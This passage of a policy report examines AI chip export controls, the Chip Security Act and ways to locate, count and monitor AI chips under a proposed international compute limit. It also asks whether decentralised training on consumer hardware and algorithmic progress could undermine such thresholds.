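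The checks on buyers have proved harder to apply than the limits on performance and volume. An exporter could correctly count the chips it sold to New Matrix, one approved buyer, without knowing who would use them. New Matrix gave an empty building near Beijing as its address, according to a New York Times investigation described in Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*. The industrial park's managers had no record of the company. Corporate records linked its owners to a private equity firm under US restrictions, and two analysts thought it might be a front.

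### A threshold for rented computing power

BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that created the control on data centres serving Chinese companies. Exports are no longer limited by a country's total, but BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely routes for diversion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

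Unlike the earlier quotas, the new threshold of about 760 H100s counts only the computing power that a data centre provides to companies based in China and other embargoed countries. An operator in Malaysia with 10,000 H100s would exceed it if Chinese customers had access to 800 of them, but not if they had access to 700. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* expresses this limit as about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is consistent with the speed of the B200.

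An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work between sites, because BIS adds together "linked data centers" that share computing resources. This resembles the MIRI draft's rule on joint work over a network. BIS also covers chips already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the Malaysian operator would need permission if it signed up enough new Chinese customers to cross the threshold, even if no chip had moved. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

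BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses posts and products for users. The same chips can therefore require a licence or not, depending on how they are used. Sellers have to rely on records of the data centre's customers, and should treat missing information as a warning sign.

Lawyers also question whether BIS has the power to do this. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It had backed a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed more. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries and promised "necessary measures". The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

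### From export quotas to an international limit

The Diffusion Rule is the closest any government has come to the tiered thresholds in the MIRI draft. BIS used a common unit, set different duties for different amounts, and left most of the counting to exporters and buyers. Since the rule never took effect, nobody knows how accurate their counts would have been or how many buyers would have split their orders.

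BIS also had an easier task than the technical body in the MIRI draft would have. It only had to count chips sold abroad, and it started each country's total at zero in 2025, ignoring chips already installed. American companies could buy unlimited chips at home, and Chinese chips didn't count unless they depended on American technology. An international limit would have to include all of these chips and start from an inventory that every party accepted.

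The Diffusion Rule would have required an approved company in Poland to open its records and building to American officials, but it would not have given Polish or Chinese officials the right to enter a data centre in Texas. A government that accepts limits in return for limits on others will want to check for itself that the others comply. It will also want some assurance that the limits will last, whereas the US government abandoned the Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it.

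A count at the point of sale also goes out of date when chips move. BIS would have required some applicants for validated status to explain how they could prove their chips were still in the approved country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers. Some members of Congress want to go further with the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks a condition of export.

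## How AI chips could be found, counted and monitored

To keep a count accurate after chips are sold, an authority has to know where each one went and how it is being used now. Most proposals start by tracing chips and treat the search for secret data centres as a supplement. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so someone breaking an agreement might not need a large building that inspectors could look for. They would still need the chips, which very few factories make.

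### From the factory to the buyer

According to If Anyone Builds It, most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. The site recommends monitoring these plants, the few companies that make high-bandwidth memory, and the factories that package the chips, test them and build them into servers.

Counting processors as they leave TSMC wouldn't separate AI chips from gaming chips, because Nvidia's current gaming cards use the same family of processes. The difference appears at packaging, when most data-centre processors get stacks of high-bandwidth memory mounted beside them. Gaming processors go to companies such as Asus or MSI, which solder them to circuit boards with cheaper memory. Counting packages with high-bandwidth memory would capture most current AI chips and no Nvidia gaming cards, but it would miss data-centre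 chips that use ordinary graphics memory, such as the L40S and the Rubin CPX.

The finished chips go to a small group of server makers, including Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo, and then mostly to large cloud and AI companies. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from the chip and server companies and compare them with what owners declare. If the records showed 2,000 H100s going to a company that had declared 1,500, inspectors would ask about the other 500. Scher and colleagues expect the records to expose secret government projects too, since even those have probably bought from the same suppliers at some point.

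Gaming cards are much harder to track. Manufacturers shipped roughly 35 million graphics cards for desktop computers in 2024 alone, compared with about 20 million AI chips in all the years up to late 2025. Shops sell the cards to anyone, and many owners later resell them. A government could make shops record every buyer, but it would then have to keep files on millions of households to find the few people with dozens of cards.

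AI chips are also a tiny part of total chip production. The semiconductor industry sells around a trillion chips a year, and the 20 million AI chips, which took several years to produce, equal about one in 50,000 of that number. But most of those trillion chips are simple components that nobody would mistake for an AI chip, so graphics cards are a more useful comparison.

### Finding clusters of different sizes

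How easily chips in use can be found depends mainly on how many are in one place. MIRI is fairly confident that governments could find clusters of 10,000 chips or more, but not those of 1,000 or fewer. An appendix to its draft agreement matches search methods to these sizes. The table lists the methods that Scher and colleagues rate as very useful to a country's own authorities, in addition to a legal duty on owners to declare their chips. The power figures are for the chips alone, at 700 watts each, and servers and cooling roughly double them.

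| H100-equivalents | Power | Most useful methods | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | Satellite images, sales records, interviews, inspections | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | Satellite images, sales records, interviews, inspections | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | Sales records, interviews, inspections | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kW | Interviews, inspections, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring | Day 100 |
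| 16 | 11 kW | Payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring | Year 2 |

This timetable is faster than the one in the drafters' notes to Article V, and it assumes governments start tracking every cluster above 1,000 before the agreement takes effect.

A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city. It needs a substation and high-voltage lines, and it gives off heat that satellites can detect. A government might disguise the data centre as an aluminium smelter or a desalination plant, which use similar amounts of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting those too. Burying the power lines would take a long time, and satellite images would show the digging.

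None of this helps find a hundred H100s, which an ordinary office building could power. For small numbers like this, police could pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips, and governments could pay owners to bring their chips in, including broken ones that someone might otherwise repair. Governments could also reward informants. The US Senate has passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected from chip smugglers, according to the news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

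Newer chips will make the search harder because they do more computation per watt. A GB200 cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s needs fewer than 4,000 chips and about 4.7 megawatts, a third less power than the H100s would need.

Foreign inspectors would have fewer tools than the local police. They couldn't run sting operations in another country, and Scher and colleagues suggest they might see only samples of the sales records. The appendix still rates those records as very useful to foreign inspectors for finding clusters as small as 16 chips. That seems optimistic, since a sample could easily miss a sale of two or three servers.

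If one country suspected another of hiding chips, it could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Officials could search vehicles leaving in the meantime, which matters because a van can carry several eight-GPU servers. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other side still wouldn't know what was in the building. The draft also limits these inspections to 20 a year in each country.

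A public dataset of AI supercomputers, compiled by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, covers only about 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. The gap mostly reflects how little owners disclose, since the compilers relied on public information. A government could demand sales records and enter buildings, so it should find much more.

Scher and colleagues use the same dataset to predict that governments would register most chips within days, because a few very large sites hold most of them. They fitted a curve to the sizes of the known clusters. Small clusters are probably less likely to appear in public sources. If so, the curve underestimates how many chips they hold, and registration would take longer than predicted.

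### The estimate that 98.5 per cent could be located

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, is more confident. Its *Plan A* (2026) is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and monitor each other's chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips.

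Investigators would begin with the giant data centres, which hold most of the chips, and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The 98.5 per cent figure is a forecast of how much of the world's computing power this would bring under monitoring, and nobody has tried it. The group's range is wide, and at the optimistic end only 0.1 per cent would escape monitoring, compared with 1.5 per cent in the headline forecast.

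The missing 1.5 per cent would still amount to about 465,000 H100-equivalents, out of the roughly 31 million that probably existed in mid-2026. That is enough for 29,000 clusters of 16. If all the missing chips could work together at the speeds MIRI assumes, they would reach the draft agreement's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in 36 minutes. In under two weeks they could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which was the size of the largest run when critics debated the MIRI draft.

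The scenario assumes a world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents by 2029, and 1.5 per cent of that would be 3 million. But it assumes a secret Chinese project has only about 500,000. These figures are consistent if the 1.5 per cent applies only to China's chips and China has about 33 million H100-equivalents by then. Astral Codex Ten also describes the estimate as the share of each country's chips that the other could be confident of monitoring.

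The danger from 500,000 hidden chips would depend on what everyone else is doing. Under Plan A, monitored companies keep developing AI with hundreds of times as much computing power. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and thinks inspectors would very likely discover it before then. Under the MIRI agreement, no one could legally train a large model, so a secret project with the same chips could have the world's most capable model within months. A search that misses 1.5 per cent of chips might be good enough for Plan A but not for a halt lasting decades.

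### Smuggled chips as a test

Smuggling is the best available test of these estimates, because the buyers already have a reason to hide their chips. Epoch AI estimates that China had 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents of smuggled computing power by the end of 2025, or 1.5 to 8 per cent of the world's stock at the time. The low end matches the share that the AI Futures Project expects to go missing. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought in 100,000 to 1 million H100s, but give no source.

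Known cases account for only part of this. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the whistleblower bill, cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. Eight deals of $100 million would buy 32,000 H100s at $25,000 a chip. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At the same price, each billion would buy up to 40,000 more chips.

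Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that tens of thousands of chips or more were smuggled into China during 2025. Epoch's researchers doubt that smuggling could supply the millions China would need to close much of the gap with the big American cloud companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the size of China's total stock as an open question and tries to estimate it in two ways, by counting chips from every source and by working out how many China's AI models would need.

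An agreement could lead owners to declare many of the smuggled chips. Smugglers hide them from American officials, but Beijing may know which data centres use them. If China joined and promised not to punish owners, most would have little reason to keep hiding them. But a Chinese government that wanted to cheat could leave these chips off its declaration. American sales records would be of limited help in finding them, because the records would show the chips going to a buyer in Malaysia or Thailand.

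### Checking how declared chips are used

Once owners have declared their chips, inspectors can count them, check their serial numbers, and install seals and cameras that reveal tampering. They would then need to find out whether the chips were training new models or only running permitted ones. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check, either by controlling where chips go or by changing their design.

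Governments could combine six largely independent kinds of check, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them:

- security features built into the chips, which could keep a signed record of their work
- network taps, devices that copy the traffic between machines
- sensors that measure physical signals such as power use
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering by each government

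A device outside the chip could, for example, limit how fast a rack of chips exchanges data with other machines. A rack answering customers' questions sends and receives mostly text, perhaps a few megabytes per second. In ordinary training, racks must repeatedly exchange updates to the whole model. If inspectors limited each rack to 10 megabytes per second, one update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The company could still serve customers, but ordinary training would almost stop.

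Developers can compress the updates and send them less often. With existing methods, a rack might compute for five minutes and then spend about fifty minutes sending the result, which would make training roughly ten times slower but not stop it. Nobody has shown that these methods work across the thousands of racks in a frontier data centre.

Inspectors could also copy the data going in and out of the racks and repeat a random sample of the jobs on their own machines. If the declared model doesn't give the recorded answer, the company must have run something else. The chance of missing every one of n forbidden jobs, when inspectors repeat a share f of all jobs, is

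(1 − f)ⁿ

If inspectors repeat one job in a thousand, a company that ran 5,000 forbidden jobs would have about a 0.7 per cent chance of escaping detection. Inspectors would also have to limit the size of each job, or a company could hide a lot of training in a few large jobs.

The main drawback is the risk to confidentiality, because the inspectors' machines would need access to the company's model and its customers' questions. A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its contents, could avoid this. In small tests, however, producing a proof took more than a million times as long as the original calculation. The method might still be practical if inspectors asked for proofs of only a tiny sample of the work.

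Regularly wiping each rack's memory could also keep a partly trained model from building up there. In a first test by the engineering company Amodo Design, proving that a rack was clean took about 24 hours, and more than 100 terabytes apparently went unwiped.

It would be simpler to check only a data centre's totals, such as the number of operations used for training. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a 2026 essay, argues that totals reveal too little about what a company is building to expose secret development.

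Much of this technology is not ready. If Anyone Builds It cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues of two to five years to develop chip features that could resist a capable government trying to cheat in secret. Less secure versions might take only months. Replacing existing chips with secure ones could take another four years, although the site expresses optimism that owners could modify existing chips in one to two. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring equipment Plan A needs would take one to two years. Until chips can be monitored remotely, the only workable options, according to If Anyone Builds It, are to gather them in inspected buildings or destroy them.

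### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Checking where a chip is requires much less than checking what it does. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance from the server can be at most

distance = c × t ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and t is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres, so it can't be in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make it arrive sooner.

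Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could use another machine near the server to answer in the chip's place. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip over the internet, so a Chinese company could still use a chip that stays in Malaysia.

The Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips that leave the United States to have some protection against diversion. On 4 December 2026 it was close to passing but not yet law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The final text was due within days.

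The version of the Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–0 in March did not force companies to add location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Commerce Department could instead accept other measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Asianet Newsable, however, describes the Act as mandating location verification.

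Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move smuggled chips before an audit if they knew when to expect it. Rehman also criticises the deadlines. The Commerce Department would have a year to require basic protection, up from 180 days in the bill's first version, and stronger features might not become compulsory for about four years. The committee's text would allow, but not require, the department to record the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory because inspectors could later use it to verify a treaty.

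The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

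Nvidia has since partly confirmed it. At the end of November the company announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track the location of processors for US government audits. The announcement suggests that tracking is practical when owners cooperate, but it does not show how well the software would withstand tampering by an owner.

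Whether the Act covers gaming cards depends on how the final text defines a covered product. The version introduced in May 2025 used existing export classifications, including 3A090. That definition would cover an exported RTX 5090, which is too fast for the gaming-card exemption, but not an RTX 5080. People who bought either card in an American shop and kept it at home would have no new duties, since the Act applies to exports and transfers abroad.

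Supporters of tighter chip controls say that home users are not their target. Brian Mast, the sponsor of a separate bill on chip exports, said it was "not about kids playing Halo on their televisions", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). An auditor can visit a data centre in Malaysia, but not every home in Germany with a gaming card. If the final definition includes the RTX 5090, the Commerce Department would therefore have to choose whether to accept records from distributors, require software that reports the card's location, or exempt such cards.

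## Whether ordinary computers could replace data-centre chips

Exempting gaming cards from registration and location checks is safe only if people can't use them to train the models that an agreement restricts. One card is far too slow for that, so the risk depends on how much training many home computers could do together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways to train a model across more than one building. A large company can spread the work over several data centres, or a community can pool its machines over the internet.

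A company could spread a training run across several data centres without using consumer hardware. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, each of which would draw more than 800 megawatts on average and be hard to hide. Pooling home computers over the internet is a bigger threat to a threshold that exempts them.

### Why chips exchange data during training

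In the simplest arrangement, every machine holds a copy of the model and works on a different batch of text. Each calculates how the parameters should change, and the machines then average their results so that they all begin the next step with the same model. In a data centre this happens several times per second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

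Home internet connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second and works out what would happen with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Sending and receiving one update, at 32 bits per parameter, would take

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

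Training would need about 235,000 updates, and sending the data for them would take roughly 5,000 years. At the speed of the links between H100s in a server, each update would take about six seconds to send.

Developers can cut this time by exchanging data less often. Under DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site takes up to 500 steps alone and then shares only the total change, which would reduce the 5,000 years to ten. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 would reduce that to about fifteen months, and sending only the most important quarter of the numbers would cut it further, to about four months. Machines can also keep calculating while they send data. Epoch AI thinks these methods could together support much larger training runs, but notes that developers have not tested many of them at scale or in combination.

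The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the model learns less from the same amount of computation. Training at eight sites instead of one wastes about a third of the computation, and Epoch AI extrapolates that a run with 10,000 sites would need six times as much as a centralised one.

DiLoCo also doesn't solve the memory problem, because every site needs a complete copy of the model. A copy of the DeepSeek-sized model, at 16 bytes per parameter, fills the memory of 336 RTX 5090s. Developers can instead give each computer a few of the model's layers and have it pass its intermediate results to the next computer. This works better as models grow, because doubling a layer's width quadruples the calculation but only doubles the data passed on.

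*Subspace Networks* (2025) reports that compressing those intermediate results let consumer GPUs on 80-megabit connections train models as effectively as a centralised system with links 1,250 times as fast. *DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a method for training models of more than 100 billion parameters over slow networks, but those networks connect computing clusters rather than homes.

### What the public runs have achieved

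The largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used data-centre chips in different places, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. A standard approximation makes it possible to check the percentage:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training text. The table compares three training runs with one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of xAI's Grok 4 run, the largest in 2025.

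| Run | Parameters | Training FLOP | Share of 5 × 10²⁶ | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 0.01% | Servers of eight H100s on three continents |
| Covenant AI (2026) | 72 billion | about 4 × 10²³, assuming a trillion tokens | 0.09% | Data-centre chips |
| Pluralis (June 2026) | 8 billion | about 5 × 10²² per trillion tokens | 0.01% per trillion tokens | Thousands of mixed GPUs, including gaming cards |

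The figure of 0.1 per cent is therefore about right for the 2025 frontier. Epoch AI says the computation used in frontier training has recently grown fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs passed 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, and the Covenant AI model used about 0.02 per cent as much.

The Pluralis run is the most relevant evidence on home computers. It included gaming cards but trained a small model. The 72-billion-parameter run trained a much larger model on AI chips. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article, treats the two runs as proof that every major objection to decentralised training has been overcome, including the objection about scale, but they don't support that conclusion.

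Volunteers have trained models on consumer hardware. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a community that finished a training run in 22 days. The same run would have taken more than three months on eight V100s, a data-centre chip Nvidia released in 2017. Even at full rated speed, eight V100s would do only about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP in three months.

Epoch AI calculates that the compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020 and would catch up with the frontier in five and a half years if both trends held, but it doubts that they will. The largest decentralised runs at the end of 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so another year of such growth would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. To use that much compute on its 72-billion-parameter model, Covenant AI would have needed more than 20 trillion tokens. Growth may already be slowing,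 although one year is limited evidence.

A training run far smaller than those at the frontier can still break a strict treaty. INTELLECT-1 used six times the computation that would require approval under the MIRI draft. Epoch AI measured Covenant AI's network, Templar, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At that rate, a run would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the draft bans training, in 13 days. Scher and colleagues would count machines that train together over a network as one cluster, but inspectors would first have to find out who was taking part.

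Changing an existing model is easier to decentralise than training a new one. In reinforcement learning, many computers can attempt problems separately and send back only their answers, which a smaller group of machines uses to update the model. Prime Intellect did this with more than 800 machines for INTELLECT-2, starting from a published model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that produced the answers did four times as much computing as those that updated the model.

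*Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) covers further training of published models on consumer-grade GPUs. It reports that training with compression had more than 40 times the throughput of training without it over slow connections, with results at least as good. Home computers therefore matter more to the draft's 10²³ FLOP limit on further training than one would expect from a comparison with frontier runs.

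### The estimate of 5 to 10 per cent of all phones and computers

Someone determined enough might try to make up for slow connections with sheer numbers. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers, linked together. Astral Codex Ten reports the result without the assumptions behind it, but a rough calculation shows which ones matter:

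share of devices = F ÷ (T × S × e)

F is the size of the run in FLOP, T the time in seconds, S the combined speed of all the devices, and e the fraction of that speed the run achieves.

Suppose the world has 5 billion phones averaging 1 TFLOP/s and 1.5 billion computers averaging 8 TFLOP/s, with gaming PCs raising the computer average. Their combined rated speed is 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second, a little over half that of the world's AI chips in mid-2026. A well-run data centre achieves about 40 per cent of its rated speed. If home devices matched that while running, but were available only half the time and lost three-quarters of the remaining work to slow connections, they would achieve 5 per cent of their rated speed. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would then need 6.8 per cent of the devices, or about 440 million.

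That falls within the AI Futures Project's range, but these are round numbers, and changing one of them moves the answer a long way.

| Assumption changed | Share of all devices |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Slow connections waste nothing | 1.7% |
| The run lasts a year | 1.9% |
| The run uses 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 34% |
| Slow connections reduce useful work fiftyfold | 85% |

The last row extends Epoch AI's extrapolation from 10,000 sites to hundreds of millions, far more than any experiment has tested. Organisers could reduce the loss by splitting each copy of the model across a group of devices. They would have to do that anyway, because training a trillion-parameter model takes 16,000 GB of memory, which is all the memory of 2,000 phones with 8 GB each.

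A few of the devices also have much of the useful speed, which an average over all of them doesn't show. At the same 5 per cent efficiency, 5.5 million RTX 5090s could do the work of the 440 million devices. They would cost $11 billion at launch prices, while about 146,000 H100s could finish the run in the same time for $3.7 billion. Anyone who can buy H100s would choose them over scattered gaming cards, but an agreement would be aimed partly at people who can't. Putting the gaming cards in one building would make them more efficient, but it would also create a cluster that inspectors could look for.

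Real networks of home computers are much smaller. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. Epoch AI puts its peak speed at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which over 100 days would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation if the machines lost no computing time to communication. Folding@home needed little communication between machines because protein simulations divide easily into separate jobs.

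Commercial networks have to pay people for the use of their cards. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports that the Utah company Salad lists more than 60,000 active consumer GPUs a day. Customers pay from $0.02 an hour, and the card's owner gets part of that. Running an RTX 4090 continuously uses $40 to $50 of electricity a month. If all 60,000 cards were RTX 4090s working at 5 per cent efficiency, they would take about 32 years to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 23 days to complete one of 10²⁴.

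Cryptocurrency rewards can attract more hardware. Tom's Hardware cites a preprint that found the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090-class cards working for Pearl, a blockchain that claimed to turn mining into AI work. The cards were multiplying random matrices and producing nothing useful, so Pearl is evidence that payments can gather computing power but doesn't show that the gathered hardware could train a model. As an upper comparison, Epoch AI uses Bitcoin, whose mining equipment and sites are worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

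Astral Codex Ten argues that even China could not secretly enlist 5 to 10 per cent of the world's devices. If a fifth of those devices are in China, it would need between a quarter and a half of the devices in the country, and tens of millions of owners would notice the heat and the drained batteries. The argument is much weaker for smaller runs, because by the calculation above, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 880,000 average devices, or 0.014 per cent of the world's total.

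### Faster gaming cards and second-hand accelerators

Consumer graphics cards are improving slowly. In 16-bit training, the RTX 4090 of 2022 reaches about 165 TFLOP/s and the RTX 5090 of 2025 about 210, a gain of 27 per cent in 27 months. At that pace, top cards would take about six and a half years to double in speed. IAPS found that data-centre chips were improving faster, so home computers are falling further behind in relative terms.

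However, a fixed threshold doesn't move with the frontier. Today someone can own 37 RTX 5090s without crossing 16 H100-equivalents. After ten more years of growth at the recent rate, the limit would be 13 top gaming cards. Astral Codex Ten expects the total computing power of consumer hardware to reach twice its current level in the mid-2030s, unless advanced AI causes an economic boom that speeds up production.

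Old data-centre chips could reach homes sooner. Astral Codex Ten says the price of a given amount of chip speed falls by 30 per cent a year. At that rate, matching the speed of a $25,000 H100 would cost about $4,200 after five years and about as much as a new RTX 5090 after seven. The cost of matching sixteen H100s would fall from $400,000 to $67,000 in five years, which many small businesses and some hobbyists could afford. Second-hand prices may not follow this trend, since they depend on how many old chips large companies sell rather than keep running.

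A reader of Astral Codex Ten described building a home computer in 2016 from old server parts because they were much cheaper than new hardware of the same power. The reader objected to any fixed limit that ordinary technical progress would eventually overtake. Hobbyists can also run an H100 at home, but they have to work around its design. Most H100s are modules for a special server board, and the version that fits a normal motherboard has no fan of its own.

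If 1 per cent of the 4 million Hopper chips that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025 went to untraced buyers, they would be enough for 2,500 clusters of sixteen chips. Under the MIRI draft, owners would need permission to sell registered chips, so most of the untraced chips would be ones sold before the agreement began.

### What a fixed limit would be worth after five years

Better algorithms change the value of a threshold much faster than better gaming cards do. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated from results published between 2012 and 2023 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (95 per cent confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the gain had reached about fourfold a year, which is a halving every six months.

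If the computation needed halves every h months, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP allows as much after t months as this amount does today:

10²⁴ × 2^(t ÷ h)

The table applies this over five years. Its last column shows how long sixteen H100s would then need to match a 2025 training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, under MIRI's assumptions about training speed. Today they would need about 1,000 years.

| Computation needed halves every | Gain per year | Value of 10²⁴ FLOP after five years | Time to match the 2025 run |
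|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8× | 2 × 10²⁵ | 51 years |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 5.5 years |
| 5 months | 5.3× | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 3 months |

At the slow rate, a legal run in five years would be roughly equivalent to training GPT-4. At the fast rate, it would be equivalent to eight times the 2025 run, and someone with sixteen unmonitored H100s could match the 2025 run in about three months.

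Even the slow rate may overstate progress for small runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested individual improvements and found that the largest gains depend on scale. Much of the measured progress came from replacing older networks with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. The other improvements together produced less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5 times a year. If only gains of that kind continued, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in five years would match a run of at most about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP today.

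This finding matters for a treaty because a ban on large training runs would confine researchers to the smaller scales where progress has been slowest. But the evidence ends in 2023, before developers began relying heavily on reinforcement learning and on training small models with the output of large ones. Training on the output of large models could be especially useful under a halt, since powerful published models would still be available to copy from.

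A much larger figure sometimes cited in this debate comes from Astral Codex Ten, which says the price per token of running AI models falls by about 98 per cent a year. That fall reflects cheaper chips and smaller models as well as better algorithms, so it does not measure how quickly a training limit becomes less effective.

### Whether a threshold must eventually reach home computers

Supporters of chip limits mostly accept that a fixed number won't work forever. They argue that it gives governments time for safety research and for revising the number. The AI Futures Project's plan assumes about ten years before computing power that nobody can track becomes a feasible alternative, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The plan also allows for measures on consumer chips if their production grows too quickly. Some supporters of a longer halt think governments could stop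 the development of more efficient chips and algorithms once it threatened to make home computers dangerous.

The opposing view is that the limit will stop working unless it is lowered far enough to cover home computers. Some AI researchers expect the next major advance to come from people who experiment with small models and publish what they find. Tens of thousands of groups might then be able to train a dangerous system, and a count of H100s would miss most of them. A participant in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden leaps requiring far less computation than the frontier uses have been rare. Gundlach and colleagues' results support this reply, since even the transformer helped most in large training runs.

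Whether gaming cards could replace data-centre chips depends mostly on the rate of algorithmic progress. In ten years' time, a top gaming card is expected to be about 2.9 times as fast as an RTX 5090. If the computation needed halves every 14 months, one such card running at 40 per cent of its rated speed would take about 170 years to match the 2025 run. With a halving time of eight months it would take two years, and with five months, less than two days. The time varies by a factor of more than 40,000 across these rates, while the expected improvement in gaming cards changes it by a factor of less than three. These times ignore memory, which would rule out the larger models on a single card, and nobody knows whether algorithms or gaming cards will keep improving at these rates for ten years.

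Even in MIRI's view, training a model at home that matched a 2025 model would not in itself be a disaster. The danger depends on how much more computation a dangerous system would need and on what everyone else has by then. A home-trained model, like hidden data-centre chips, would matter less under Plan A than under a complete halt. Someone who expects AI developed under supervision to provide a defence can therefore accept a threshold that exempts home computers for longer than someone who wants every model to stay below a fixed level.

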